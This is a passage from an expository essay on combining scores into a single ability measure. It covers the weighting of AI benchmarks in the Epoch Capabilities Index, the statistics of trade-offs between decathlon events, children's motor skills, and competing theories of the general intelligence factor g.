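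The fitting process determines the weights in the ECI, so nobody sets them by hand. For a model that scores around 50% on a benchmark, the benchmark's influence on the estimated ability grows roughly with the square of its slope. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much for a model with an ability near 145. ARC-AGI would get this extra weight because it separates models sharply, regardless of how useful visual puzzles are.

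The choice of benchmarks acts as a second set of weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the models would have answered no new questions. They also think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, much as the decathlon leans towards speed. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes Epoch AI's plan to let users who disagree with its choice of benchmarks pick their own. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field.

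### When the rule picks the winner

Suppose system A scores 90 on a coding test and 40 on an image-reading test, while system B scores 60 and 65.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 65 | 62.5 | A |
| Average, 40% coding and 60% images | 60 | 63 | B |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 62.4 | B |
| Best score only | 90 | 65 | A |
| Worst score only | 40 | 60 | B |

If coding has weight w, A's average is 40 + 50w and B's is 65 − 5w. These are equal when w is 25/55, or about 45%. People who choose different weights for coding will still agree on the winner if their weights are all above or all below this value.

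Equal weights are not neutral either, because the result can depend on whether the scores are standardised first. Suppose the standard deviation across all the systems on the market is 20 points for coding scores and 10 for image scores. A's lead of 30 points in coding is 1.5 standard deviations, and B's lead of 25 points on images is 2.5. With equal weights, A wins on the raw scores and B wins on the standardised ones.

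The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product. For a given sum, it is lower when the scores are further apart. Chèze therefore recommends multiplying scores in the decathlon, assuming that the event should reward versatility. In a contest with two events, scores of 65 and 65 have a lower sum than 40 and 100 but a higher product. Chèze scores each result as a ratio to a reference performance. Multiplying the ten scores also makes the reference performances cancel out of any comparison between two athletes, so nobody has to choose them.

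The ranking still depends on value judgements, because multiplying treats a 1% improvement as worth the same in every event. Chèze's rule ranks athletes in the same order as a formula that Barrow tried and rejected, which divides the product of the six distances by the product of the four times. Barrow objected that some events leave far more room for improvement than others. Cutting a 100-metre time from 10.6 to 10.5 seconds is a considerable feat but a gain of less than 1%, while a slow 1500-metre runner who saves 10 seconds gains about 4%.

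Multiplication does not always favour the all-rounder. Chèze cites the precedent of combined climbing, in which organisers multiplied each climber's ranks in three disciplines and the lowest product won. Under that rule, a climber who came first, eighth and eighth (a product of 64) would beat one who came fifth three times (125), even though the second climber's ranks have the lower sum.

Two systems can be ranked without choosing weights only when one scores at least as high as the other on every test and higher on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. The dominant system cannot finish behind under any rule that never penalises a higher score. When each system leads on some test, either can win if a test where it leads is given enough weight. The right weights depend on what someone wants the systems for, so the scores alone aren't enough to choose them. A company that needs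 a programmer and a company that needs to read scanned forms can rank A and B differently without either making a mistake.

Without a choice of weights, the results give only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs but not others. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) notes that people may be able to compare things without being able to measure them, and expects only a partial ordering even among versions of the same AI system.

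Dominance also becomes rare as the number of tests grows. With ten unrelated tests, the chance that one of two random systems dominates the other is 1 in 512. Dominance is much more common when the tests are correlated. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the chance for k tests is 2/(k + 1), which is 67% for two tests, 18% for ten and 3% for 59. So even with a sizeable general factor, most pairs of systems compared on many tests can't be ranked until someone chooses weights.

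Schütz and Tofallis (2024), in *A multiplicative approach to decathlon scoring based on efficient frontiers*, used dominance to sort decathletes into layers. They set aside every athlete whom no one else dominated, then repeated the step with those who remained. This did not rank athletes within a layer, so a full ranking still required a scoring formula. Their formula has nine constants that affect the ranking, compared with 30 in the official tables.

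### What ten points mean

A score can rank systems correctly and still mislead about the size of the gaps between them. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal gaps represent equal amounts, so the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that AI capability has no such scale. If one student answers six out of ten mathematics questions correctly and another answers four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say that the first is 50% better.

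In the ECI, the size of the gaps between systems' scores depends on the S-shaped curve assumed to relate ability to benchmark results. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% both count as one unit of ability. If the curve were a straight line, the first rise would count for about 1.5 times as much as the second. Ho and colleagues tested a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, and Lewis reports that it fitted the data as well as the S-shaped curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. The benchmark results therefore do not show that the two rises represent equal gains in ability.

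Lewis accepts that this choice affects details more than the overall picture. He sees a more serious problem in the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, only shifted or stretched. The method relies on this assumption to separate improvements in the models from changes in the tests. Without it, the results establish the order of the models but not the distances between them. The tests have changed, because designers build new benchmarks to tell current models apart. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He suggests that this may explain part of an apparent acceleration in AI progress that year, though he calls the evidence "far from conclusive".

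Using a natural unit does not solve the problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If every minute represented the same amount of ability, that upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the ECI, the same upgrade was a gain of 5 points, from 150 to 155. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The two measures rank models similarly, but the ECI shows steady progress while the time horizon shows exponential growth.

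Epoch AI calls the ECI linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that absolute values are meaningless and that other things people care about need not rise in step with the index. Under the fitted curve, linearity means that a ten-point rise multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale. But that factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML, so a point means different things on different benchmarks. Lewis argues that even if the factor were the same on every benchmark, the index would be "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because it would measure success at answering benchmark questions.

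Some readers of Lewis's essay replied that people who work on these measures already agree with most of this. Another pointed out that temperature scales also began as conventions, and that engineers judge a measure by whether it predicts the outcomes they need. Ho and colleagues note that many uses of their scores do not require each unit to have an intuitive meaning. These are good reasons to keep using such scales for prediction, but a straight line on a chart still does not prove that ability is growing at a constant rate.

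Units also affect rankings when several scores are combined into one total. Ranking systems by geometric mean is the same as ranking them by the average logarithm of their scores, so B beats A in the example above only because the units of each test changed. Westera's change to the exponent C similarly put Dvořák ahead of Šebrle.

### A decathlon for AI

Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016), in *I-athlon*, proposed testing AI systems in a series of different events, as in a decathlon. The three IBM researchers wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. They listed 21 candidate events, including translation, planning, image understanding and control of a body in a virtual world. In one example, a system would have to put the shuffled frames of a video back in order. Software would generate and mark new tests, which would make it harder to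 prepare for specific questions.

Each event would have five levels. The organisers would base the first four on human proficiency, measured by giving large numbers of people the same tests. The fifth would require exceeding the top human level by a set factor. A standard formula would turn the levels into a total, which would matter more than any single event because the aim was to encourage broadly capable systems rather than "narrow savants". Most events would also combine a few abilities, to prevent developers from bundling separate specialist programs with a switch that selected the right one for each event.

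The five levels give very different events a common scale, and the cap at level five limits how far one extreme strength can make up for weaknesses elsewhere. A program that barely passed the superhuman threshold would score the same as one that exceeded it a thousandfold. But adding the levels would count the step from two to three as equal to the step from four to five, and would count each step equally in events as different as translation and planning. Adams and colleagues left the formula open. They recognised that the events "are not equal in intelligence value" and that people might struggle to agree on their relative worth.

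## What decathlon results show about a general athletic ability

Decathlon results directly test the athletic quotient, because the same people compete in all ten events. If there are trade-offs between strength, speed and endurance, some correlations between events should be negative.

### Ten events and 45 correlations

Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade-offs and individual quality in decathletes*, collected the personal bests of 611 male decathletes at American colleges. They converted running times into speeds so that a higher figure was better in every event. The correlations between all 45 pairs of events were positive, ranging from 0.20 for the shot put and the 1500 metres to 0.84 for the shot put and the discus. Even the javelin and the high jump, which seem to have little in common, correlated at 0.53.

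The 45 correlations average 0.51, slightly above the 0.45 to 0.50 that Gignac and Szodorai give for human mental tests. The first principal component accounts for about 57% of the variance, near the top of Krakauer's range of 40 to 60% for mental tests. In this group, an athletic quotient would therefore summarize ten events about as well as g summarizes a set of mental tests, which is better than critics of the athletic quotient argument had expected.

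The decathlon's bias towards sprinting speed helps to explain the high figure. The 1500 metres, the only endurance event, loads at 0.42 on the first component, while the other nine events load between 0.69 and 0.86. Its correlation with the 400 metres is 0.58, but its correlations with the other eight events average only 0.25. The athletes also came from all three divisions of American college sport, so they probably differed a good deal in coaching and training, which affect every event.

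### Trade-offs among top athletes

In 2002 the biologist Van Damme and three colleagues at the University of Antwerp looked for trade-offs between events in the results of 600 world-class decathletes. To their surprise, every pair of events correlated positively in these results too. Physiologists had expected at least some negative correlations, because sprinting depends on fast muscle fibres, which tire quickly, while distance running depends on slower fibres that resist fatigue, and a muscle cannot consist mostly of both.

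Negative correlations appeared only when the team accounted for differences in overall ability. Among the 133 athletes with more than 8,000 points, speed over 100 metres correlated at −0.21 with speed over 1500 metres. The team then returned to all 600 athletes and calculated partial correlations, which estimate how two events are related among athletes with equal results in the other eight. The 1500 metres was now negatively related to both the 100 metres and the shot put. Of the other 43 pairs of events, 13 were still positively related and 30 showed no clear relation.

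In HealthDay's *The Ten-Sport Trade-Off* (2002), Robbie Wilson, a member of the team, said that the trade-off occurs "within each individual". Harmon Brown, a throwing coach who chaired USA Track & Field's sports medicine committee, had another explanation. He said that most decathletes despise the 1500 metres and train little for it, because preparing well takes a lot of time and it is only one event of ten. If he is right, the negative correlation comes from how athletes divide their training time, which a coach can change, and not from their muscles.

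The Antwerp team also compared each athlete's best standardised score with his average over all ten events. Athletes with higher best scores tended to have lower averages (r = −0.37). This is surprising because the best score is one of the ten in the average and should raise it. The team connected the result with the principle of allocation, an idea from ecology that excelling at one task lowers average performance in the others.

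Kenny, Sprevak and colleagues (2005), in *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon*, replied with results from the 92 decathletes who had competed at the previous five Olympic Games. They reported the opposite, that success at this level required fairly high and uniform results in every event. But Wilson had also told HealthDay that the best decathletes were good at everything without excelling in one discipline. The two groups therefore agreed about who wins decathlons but disagreed about whether excelling in one event makes an athlete worse at the others. Results from Olympians alone cannot settle that disagreement, because athletes with several poor events rarely qualify.

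In Ironman triathlons, the correlations between disciplines depend on how researchers group the athletes. Competitors swim 3.8 km, cycle 180 km and run 42.2 km. Calsbeek and Careau (2019), in *Survival of the Fastest*, analysed 110,134 athletes in 86 of these races. When they pooled finishers of all speeds, athletes who were fast in one discipline tended to be fast in the others. When they compared only athletes who finished within the same hour, faster runners tended to be slower swimmers and cyclists, except in the fastest group. They concluded that only elite triathletes can be true generalists.

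Grouping athletes by finishing time also selects them on a total, which by itself produces much of this pattern. If the total were fixed and the three times varied equally, the correlations between them would average −0.5. This does not explain why the trade-off was absent among the fastest athletes, who also finished within a narrow range of times.

### How corrections can create trade-offs

Walker and Caddigan reject the methods that earlier researchers used to remove differences in overall ability, one of which was to keep only the top performers. Selecting athletes by their total lowers the correlations between events, but Walker and Caddigan overstate the effect when they say it is guaranteed to produce a negative correlation. If ten events all correlated at 0.3, keeping the top 22% of athletes, the same proportion as 133 out of 600, would reduce each correlation to about 0.02. Two events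 that were only weakly related to begin with could correlate at −0.21 in the selected group without any trade-off.

Partial correlations can mislead even without selection. Consider the 100 metres (event 1), the 1500 metres (event 2) and the 400 metres (event 3). The partial correlation between the first two, with the third held constant, is

(r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

In the college data, the 100 metres and 1500 metres correlate at 0.23 with each other, and at 0.75 and 0.58 respectively with the 400 metres. After controlling for the 400 metres, the correlation between the 100 and 1500 metres is −0.38. The 400 metres draws on both speed and endurance, so if two athletes run it in the same time, the slower sprinter probably has more endurance. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that speed reduces endurance.

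The same problem may affect a newer result. Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance*, modelled 8,668 decathlons by 1,007 athletes and found that faster 100-metre times went with slower 1500-metre times. Their model predicts each event from the athlete's age, his usual level in that event and his results in all the earlier events of the same decathlon, including the 400 metres. They warn that the associations they found may not be causal.

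Wilson and other colleagues used another method in a 2014 study of soccer players. They used the first principal component to predict each result, then correlated the prediction errors. An athlete who does better than predicted in one event must do worse than predicted in others. When k events all correlate equally, the errors correlate at −1/(k − 1), however strong the original correlations were. That is −0.11 for ten events and −0.25 for the five tests in the soccer study. When Walker and Caddigan tried the method on simulated decathlon data, its estimates were too low by 0.11 on average.

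Every principal component after the first has to be uncorrelated with it. If the first gives all events positive weights, each later one must therefore combine positive and negative weights, whether or not the events conflict. Some researchers have nevertheless treated these opposite signs as evidence of a trade-off.

Walker and Caddigan instead adapted a method that the geneticist Sewell Wright published in 1932 to compare parts of the body without the influence of overall size. The method gives each event a loading on a "quality" factor, which is its loading on the first principal component, reduced slightly to avoid subtracting too much. It then subtracts the product of two events' loadings from their correlation. For the 100 metres and 1500 metres, this gives 0.23 − (0.75 × 0.40) = −0.07. In 2,500 simulated datasets, the method's average error was close to zero.

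| Pair of events | Raw correlation | Partial correlation | Correlation of prediction errors | Wright's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot put and discus | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| 100 m and long jump | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 400 m and 1500 m | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 100 m and discus | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| 400 m and discus | 0.41 | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.14 |
| 100 m and 1500 m | 0.23 | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.07 |

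The 100 metres and the discus appear either unrelated or in strong conflict, depending on the method. With Wright's method, 33 of the 45 adjusted correlations are between −0.1 and 0.1, and the most negative are −0.14. The estimate for the 100 metres and 1500 metres is −0.07, with a 95% error interval from −0.16 to 0.02, so there may be no trade-off between them. Wright's method is also limited because its scaling makes the adjusted correlations average zero. If some are positive, others must be negative, so small negative values are weak evidence of a trade-off.

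Walker and Caddigan calculated how large the trade-off would be if a correlation of −0.07 did reflect one. A physical change that made an athlete 42.7 seconds faster over 1500 metres, enough to move him from the middle of the college field to the top 2.5%, would make him 0.064 seconds slower over 100 metres. At the 2014 championship of the top college division, that would have lowered an athlete's finish in the 100 metres by an average of 1.5 places. Under the official scoring tables, an athlete with initial times of 4 minutes 50 seconds and 11.0 seconds would gain about 280 points in the 1500 metres and lose about 14 in the 100 metres.

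### How a positive correlation can hide a trade-off

A path model, another of Wright's inventions, traces correlations back to assumed causes. Walker and Caddigan use one to show that two events can correlate positively even when a real trade-off exists between them. In their example, a quality factor such as training improves both events, with a path coefficient of 0.7 for each. This means that an increase of one standard deviation in quality improves each result by 0.7 standard deviations. A bodily trait, such as the proportion of slow muscle fibres, improves one event and worsens the other, with coefficients of +0.4 and −0.4. If the two causes are independent, each contributes the product of its coefficients to the correlation:

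r = (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.4 × −0.4) = 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33

Athletes who are better at one event therefore tend to be better at the other. But among athletes of equal quality, the correlation would be −0.16/0.51, or about −0.31. If a training programme raised the bodily trait by half a standard deviation and changed nothing else, one event would improve by 0.2 standard deviations and the other would worsen by the same amount. A coach who saw only the positive correlation might expect both to improve.

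A negative correlation can also arise without this kind of trade-off. Suppose one trait helps only sprinting, another helps only endurance, and people with more of the first tend to have less of the second. Sprinting and endurance results would then correlate negatively, even though neither trait harms performance in any event.

A first component with all-positive loadings does not prove that one factor affects every event. Walker and Caddigan simulated ten performances with three causes. One bodily trait affected the first five performances, another affected the last five, and a quality factor had a small effect on six of the ten. No cause affected all ten, but all the loadings on the first component had the same sign. The four performances that the quality factor did not affect could still have loadings of that sign because they correlated with performances that it did affect.

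The simulation shows that the sign of the loadings is weak evidence for a general factor, but the size of the component also matters. If the path coefficients are 0.6 for the bodily traits and 0.3 for quality, and quality affects three performances in each group, the first component accounts for 27% of the variance and the second for 24%, so neither stands out. In the college data, the first component accounts for 57%. Overlapping causes could also produce a component of that size, but many of them would have to affect a wide range of events.

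If one factor does affect all ten events, it might reflect training, diet and health, or it might be built into the body. The correlations look alike in both cases. As an example of a built-in factor, Walker and Caddigan give shorter heels, which improve both sprinting and endurance. Genes that affect how strongly muscles respond to any kind of training could have the same effect. An athletic quotient that reflected built-in factors would be closer to what people usually mean by athleticism than one that reflected training, diet and health, which would largely measure how well prepared someone is.

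The two explanations are also hard to separate because naturally gifted athletes may train harder and attract better coaches. Researchers could raise animals with identical food, exercise and exposure to disease, but they cannot do this with people. Walker and Caddigan suggest that training and health should vary less among elite athletes, so the positive correlations among the 600 world-class decathletes may largely reflect differences in their bodies.

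### Differences between athletes and changes within them

With repeated results from the same athletes, researchers can ask separately whether better throwers are also better runners and whether an athlete whose throwing improves becomes a worse runner. *Detecting Performance Trade-offs Using Multivariate Mixed Models* (Careau and Wilson, 2017) illustrates the distinction with writing. A person who writes faster than usual is likely to make more mistakes. But some people write both quickly and well, so a comparison between people may show that slower writers make more mistakes.

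In the same year, Careau and Wilson's *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'* analysed 6,418 decathlons and heptathlons (the seven-event women's competition) by 1,369 elite athletes. After allowing for age, experience and wind, it found strong trade-offs between throwing, jumping and running when comparing different athletes. This is surprising because the usual explanation for positive correlations is that differences between athletes hide the trade-offs within each one. Selection on total points may partly explain the result, because it can by itself make correlations between athletes negative.

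Careau and Wilson also found a trade-off between throwing and running that emerged as athletes aged. *Performance and Health in Combined Events* (2025), a research review, reports that throwing results in Careau and Wilson's data improved with age while running and jumping results declined. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that shot-put distances rose through a career while 400-metre times were best in the early twenties. A single score would not show such a change if the gains and losses cancelled out.

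Changes within one athlete are better evidence of a trade-off than differences between athletes, but they do not identify its cause. Athletes may gain weight and strength as they age, which would help their throwing and slow their running, or they may spend more time practising the technical events. Retirement could also contribute, because athletes who get worse at both running and throwing are more likely to stop competing and disappear from the data than those whose throwing improves as their running declines.

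### Athletes and abilities missing from the data

All of the decathlon samples leave out people who could not be competitive in ten events. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such data are unlikely to include specialists in one or two events. An imaginary decathlete who equalled the world record in every event would score 12,676 points, compared with 10,669 for one who equalled the best result ever achieved in each event during a decathlon. The gap of about 2,000 points shows how far specialists surpass even the best all-rounders. Marathon runners and powerlifters are also missing, and the decathlon has no event that resembles either sport.

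Including such specialists would lower the correlations, but they are rare. Suppose marathon speed and lifting strength correlate at 0.5 among ordinary adults, and specialists make up 2% of the population. Half of the specialists are three standard deviations above the mean in running and one below it in lifting, and the other half are the reverse. Including them lowers the correlation only to about 0.40. People who are ill, old or very unfit are also missing from the decathlon data, and including them would probably raise the correlations.

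Researchers who study the movement skills of ordinary people have argued for a century about whether a general factor exists. The meta-analysis *The relationship between motor competence and physical fitness* traces the idea of a general motor ability to 1927 and the rival idea of task-specific motor abilities to 1968. It also mentions a later proposal that abilities become more specific with age.

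Evidence from children supports a single score much less than evidence from decathletes does. Sigmundsson, Newell and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Specificity of Motor Skills Hypothesis*, gave 80 children aged seven and eight 12 tasks, including building with bricks, threading a lace, catching a ball and balancing on one leg. The correlations between tasks averaged about 0.17, and a few were slightly negative. The first component accounted for 25% of the variance, less than half the figure for the college decathletes. Placing bricks and placing pegs, two similar tests of hand skill, correlated at 0.06. Sigmundsson and colleagues conclude that children learn motor skills largely one at a time.

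Some of these tasks were too easy to distinguish between the children, so their scores could not correlate strongly with anything. The average for one walking task was 0.05 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 5. Unreliable scores also weaken correlations, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the reliability of every task were only 0.5, the average correlation without measurement error would be about 0.34, still well below the decathletes' 0.51. The kinds of task probably matter more. Most decathlon events reward explosive power, while threading a lace and balancing on one leg require little of it.

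In *Associations Between Executive Functions and Physical Fitness in Preschool Children*, Veraksa, Tvardovskaya and colleagues (2021) tested whether a single factor could explain children's fitness scores. They measured how well 261 children aged five and six could jump, stretch, run a short shuttle course and throw a tennis ball with each hand. After adjusting the scores for age and sex, they found that a one-factor model fitted badly, scoring 0.77 on an index where 0.95 is the usual minimum. A model with two factors, one for throwing and one for everything else, fitted almost perfectly.

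This is weaker evidence against a general ability than it appears. The throwing factor seems to rest on the same task done with the right hand and then the left. Scores on two such similar tests will usually correlate more closely with each other than with the rest, and that alone can make a one-factor model fail. The two factors also correlated at 0.58, so a model in which both load at about 0.76 on a general factor would fit equally well. The results therefore rule out a single factor that explains everything the tests share, but they are consistent with a general factor alongside a more specific throwing ability.

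Researchers who design motor tests still disagree about whether to report one general ability or several separate ones. *Examination of Construct Validity and Criterion-Related Validity of the German Motor Test* (2021) starts from the view that no single characteristic can adequately describe the motor system, and distinguishes endurance, strength, speed, coordination and flexibility. Bös and Mechling (2026), in *Dimensions of psychomotor performance*, also favour separate abilities, based on 47 measures of 342 ten-year-old boys. They require evidence that each ability is one-dimensional before they use it to explain performance. Hands, McIntyre and Parker (2018), in *The General Motor Ability Hypothesis*, propose reviving the idea of a single general ability, and note that most motor tests already produce one composite score. In their model, general ability emerges from biological and environmental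 influences and can change over a person's life, so it need not be fixed at birth.

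## What human test scores show, and what may cause the pattern

Human mental tests correlate with one another about as strongly as decathlon events do. The general factor, g, usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in a set of intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021). Psychologists mostly accept this pattern but disagree about its cause, and about how much a profile of separate abilities adds to a single score.

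### How general the general factor is

Tests from one publisher might correlate because the designers chose tests that go together. A better check is to give the same people tests from several publishers. In the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, twins and many of their relatives took 42 tests from three batteries (sets of tests designed to be given together). The blogger Dalliard reports in *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* that all 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. In 2004 the psychologist Wendy Johnson and colleagues calculated a g factor from each battery and found the three statistically indistinguishable. A second study found the same in 2008 with five batteries.

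The scores people receive agree less closely, because every battery also measures specific abilities and has some measurement error. Total scores from different IQ tests typically correlate at about 0.8.

The general factor also appears in tests whose designers tried to avoid it. The 1989 edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery aimed to measure nine broad abilities, and its manual largely ignored g. Yet the battery's 29 subtests all correlated positively with one another, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.73. When the psychologist John Carroll reanalysed the results, g accounted for 59% of the variance that the subtests shared, more than the nine broad abilities together. The psychologist J. P. Guilford proposed as many as 160 separate abilities and reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations in his data were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested university students,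 and after a later reanalysis corrected for range restriction and similar problems, all the correlations were positive.

Negative correlations occur, but rarely. For his 1938 study, Thurstone gave 57 tests to 240 people and calculated 1,596 correlations. The lowest, −0.22, was between a vocabulary test and a test of identifying pictured hands as left or right. The next two, −0.16 and −0.12, also paired a verbal test with a visual one. With so many pairs and so few people, chance could explain some of these values. Chance is a less likely explanation for results Thurstone published in 1941 from 710 schoolchildren, in which a test of circling Xs among scattered letters correlated at −0.14 to −0.16 with three reading tests. Still, with a correlation of −0.16, one test predicts less than 3% of the variance in the other.

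### Keeping both a score and a profile

Most psychologists now arrange mental abilities in a hierarchy of g, broad abilities and narrow ones. The best-known version is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, which combines the work of Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallized ability (using acquired knowledge) and short-term memory. Holden and Tanenbaum count eight broad abilities, but researchers still disagree on the number.

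The model divides the variance in each test's scores among the levels. Suppose a vocabulary test loads at 0.8 on crystallized ability, which in turn loads at 0.8 on g. The test's loading on g is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so g accounts for 0.64², or 41%, of the variance in vocabulary scores. Crystallized ability accounts for 64% of the variance, which includes the 41% due to g and another 23% that is independent of g. The remaining 36% is specific to the test or due to error.

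A test based on the model can therefore report both a composite score and a profile from the same results. The fourth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson battery combines ten standard subtests into a score for general intellectual ability and also gives separate scores for crystallized ability, fluid reasoning and short-term working memory. Two people with the same composite score can have quite different profiles.

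CHC describes how test scores group together but does not explain why. Kato and Scherbaum (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance*, call it agnostic about the nature of g. Researchers can use the model whether they think g is a real mental ability or a by-product of many separate processes.

### One common cause

Spearman proposed that every test draws on one general ability, g, and on an ability specific to that test. If so, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings on g, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. Among people with equal g, the tests should not correlate.

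Larger data sets contradicted this, because tests of similar skills still correlate after researchers remove the effect of g. Later models therefore added broad abilities. Many psychologists still regard g as a cause at the top of the hierarchy, but they have not agreed on what it is. Proposals include the speed of information processing, working memory, control of attention and the functioning of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this lack of consensus, after a century of research, as the theory's main weakness.

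### Many small processes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind has a large number of small elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose there are only five mental processes, A to E, which vary equally between people and are unrelated to one another. Each of ten tests uses a different set of three processes, and a person's score is the sum of the three. A vocabulary test might use A, B and C, an arithmetic test A, B and D, and a puzzle test C, D and E. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ processes and have m in common, their correlation is

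r = m / √(n₁ × n₂)

Vocabulary and arithmetic share two processes, so they correlate at 2/3, or 0.67. Vocabulary and puzzles share one and correlate at 0.33. Any two sets of three processes chosen from five must overlap, so all 45 correlations are positive. Thirty are 0.67 and fifteen are 0.33.

The first principal component of these ten tests explains 60% of the variance, and the next four explain 10% each. Every test has a loading of 0.77 on the first component. An analyst would find a general factor whose share of the variance is at the top of the usual range for intelligence tests, although no process affects more than six of the ten tests. The factor corresponds to each person's total across the five processes. Improving process A would raise only six of the scores, whereas improving a single common cause would raise all ten.

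Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, raised several objections to sampling. If tests correlate because they share elements, tests that seem to have a lot in common should correlate strongly. But repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, and less strongly than vocabulary correlates with arranging patterned blocks. Raven's matrices have some of the highest loadings on g even though they use a single type of visual puzzle. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and spare another that usually correlates with it, although losing shared elements should harm both. Jensen compared such abilities to two electric motors running on the same battery. Both slow down as the battery runs low, but one can break without affecting the other.

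*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* questions how robust the findings behind these objections are. More fundamentally, Thomson never identified the bonds, so nobody can independently check which ones two tests share. Random sampling also doesn't explain why tests form broad groups such as verbal and spatial ability.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, called mutualism, in which abilities that start out unrelated become correlated because each helps the others develop. This would not require a common cause or overlapping tests. For instance, a child with a larger vocabulary can follow more complicated explanations, and reasoning well makes it easier to work out what new words mean.

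The model borrows its equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of one ability, aᵢ is its growth rate and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from another ability, j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. The first part of the equation produces S-shaped growth that levels off at Kᵢ, and the second adds the help. Growth stops when

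xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so an ability's final level is its own limit plus a contribution from each of the others.

The contributions can be small. Suppose ten abilities have limits that are unrelated and vary by the same amount between people, and each ability adds 7.5% of its own level to each of the others. Each pair of final levels then correlates at 0.50, about the average for real mental tests. If all the abilities help one another equally, the model produces exactly the same correlations as a common cause with equal loadings, so researchers can't tell the two explanations apart using test scores from a single occasion.

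Repeated testing might help to test mutualism, which implies that abilities should become more closely related as children develop. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) analysed tests of 17,979 American children on up to seven occasions between the start of kindergarten and fifth grade. The loadings on g did not rise consistently. For mathematics, the loading was 0.88 at the start and 0.84 at the end. Variation specific to each subject grew instead, as one would expect if children put different amounts of effort into different subjects. The loading of mathematics scores on a separate mathematics factor rose from about zero to 0.41 in fourth grade.

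This counts against a simple version of mutualism in which the links keep strengthening throughout primary school, but it doesn't rule out one in which most of the mutual help happens before age five. Results for other ages are also mixed. Blum and Holling (2017) combined 408 studies in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns* and found that correlations between tests increased somewhat with age.

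### Overlapping executive processes

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is a version of sampling that specifies the processes. Many different tests draw on the executive processes that direct attention, which include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and updating working memory. Each test also draws on processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes. Tests of fluid reasoning rely most on executive processes, which would explain why Raven's matrices load so highly on g despite their narrow content.

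In Thomson's model, a strength in one process can make up for a weakness in any other. In process overlap theory, a strong spatial process can make up for a weak spatial one but not for poor executive control, because a person must meet both the spatial and the executive demands of a question to answer it correctly. If the chance of meeting the executive demand is 0.5 and the chance of meeting the spatial demand is 0.9, the chance of a correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Raising the spatial chance to 1 would lift the result only to 0.50. Weak executive processes therefore limit performance on many kinds of test.

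Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes: 50 executive, 50 verbal, 50 spatial and 50 specific to fluid reasoning. On average, a verbal or spatial question used six executive processes and 14 from its own domain, while a reasoning question used 14 executive processes and six specific to fluid reasoning. A hierarchical model with g at the top and three broad abilities below it fitted the simulated scores well. Process overlap theory can therefore reproduce the structure of CHC, unlike Thomson's original model.

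The theory fitted data from real people less well than simulated data. In the simulation, three separate measures of executive processes each explained about 16% of the variance in g. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier datasets, with 1,422 participants in total, only one executive function made a contribution of its own. They attribute this largely to poor measurement, since laboratory tests of attention are often unreliable and no real task isolates a single process. They may be right, but an important prediction of the theory still lacks support.

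### Shalizi's argument and Dalliard's reply

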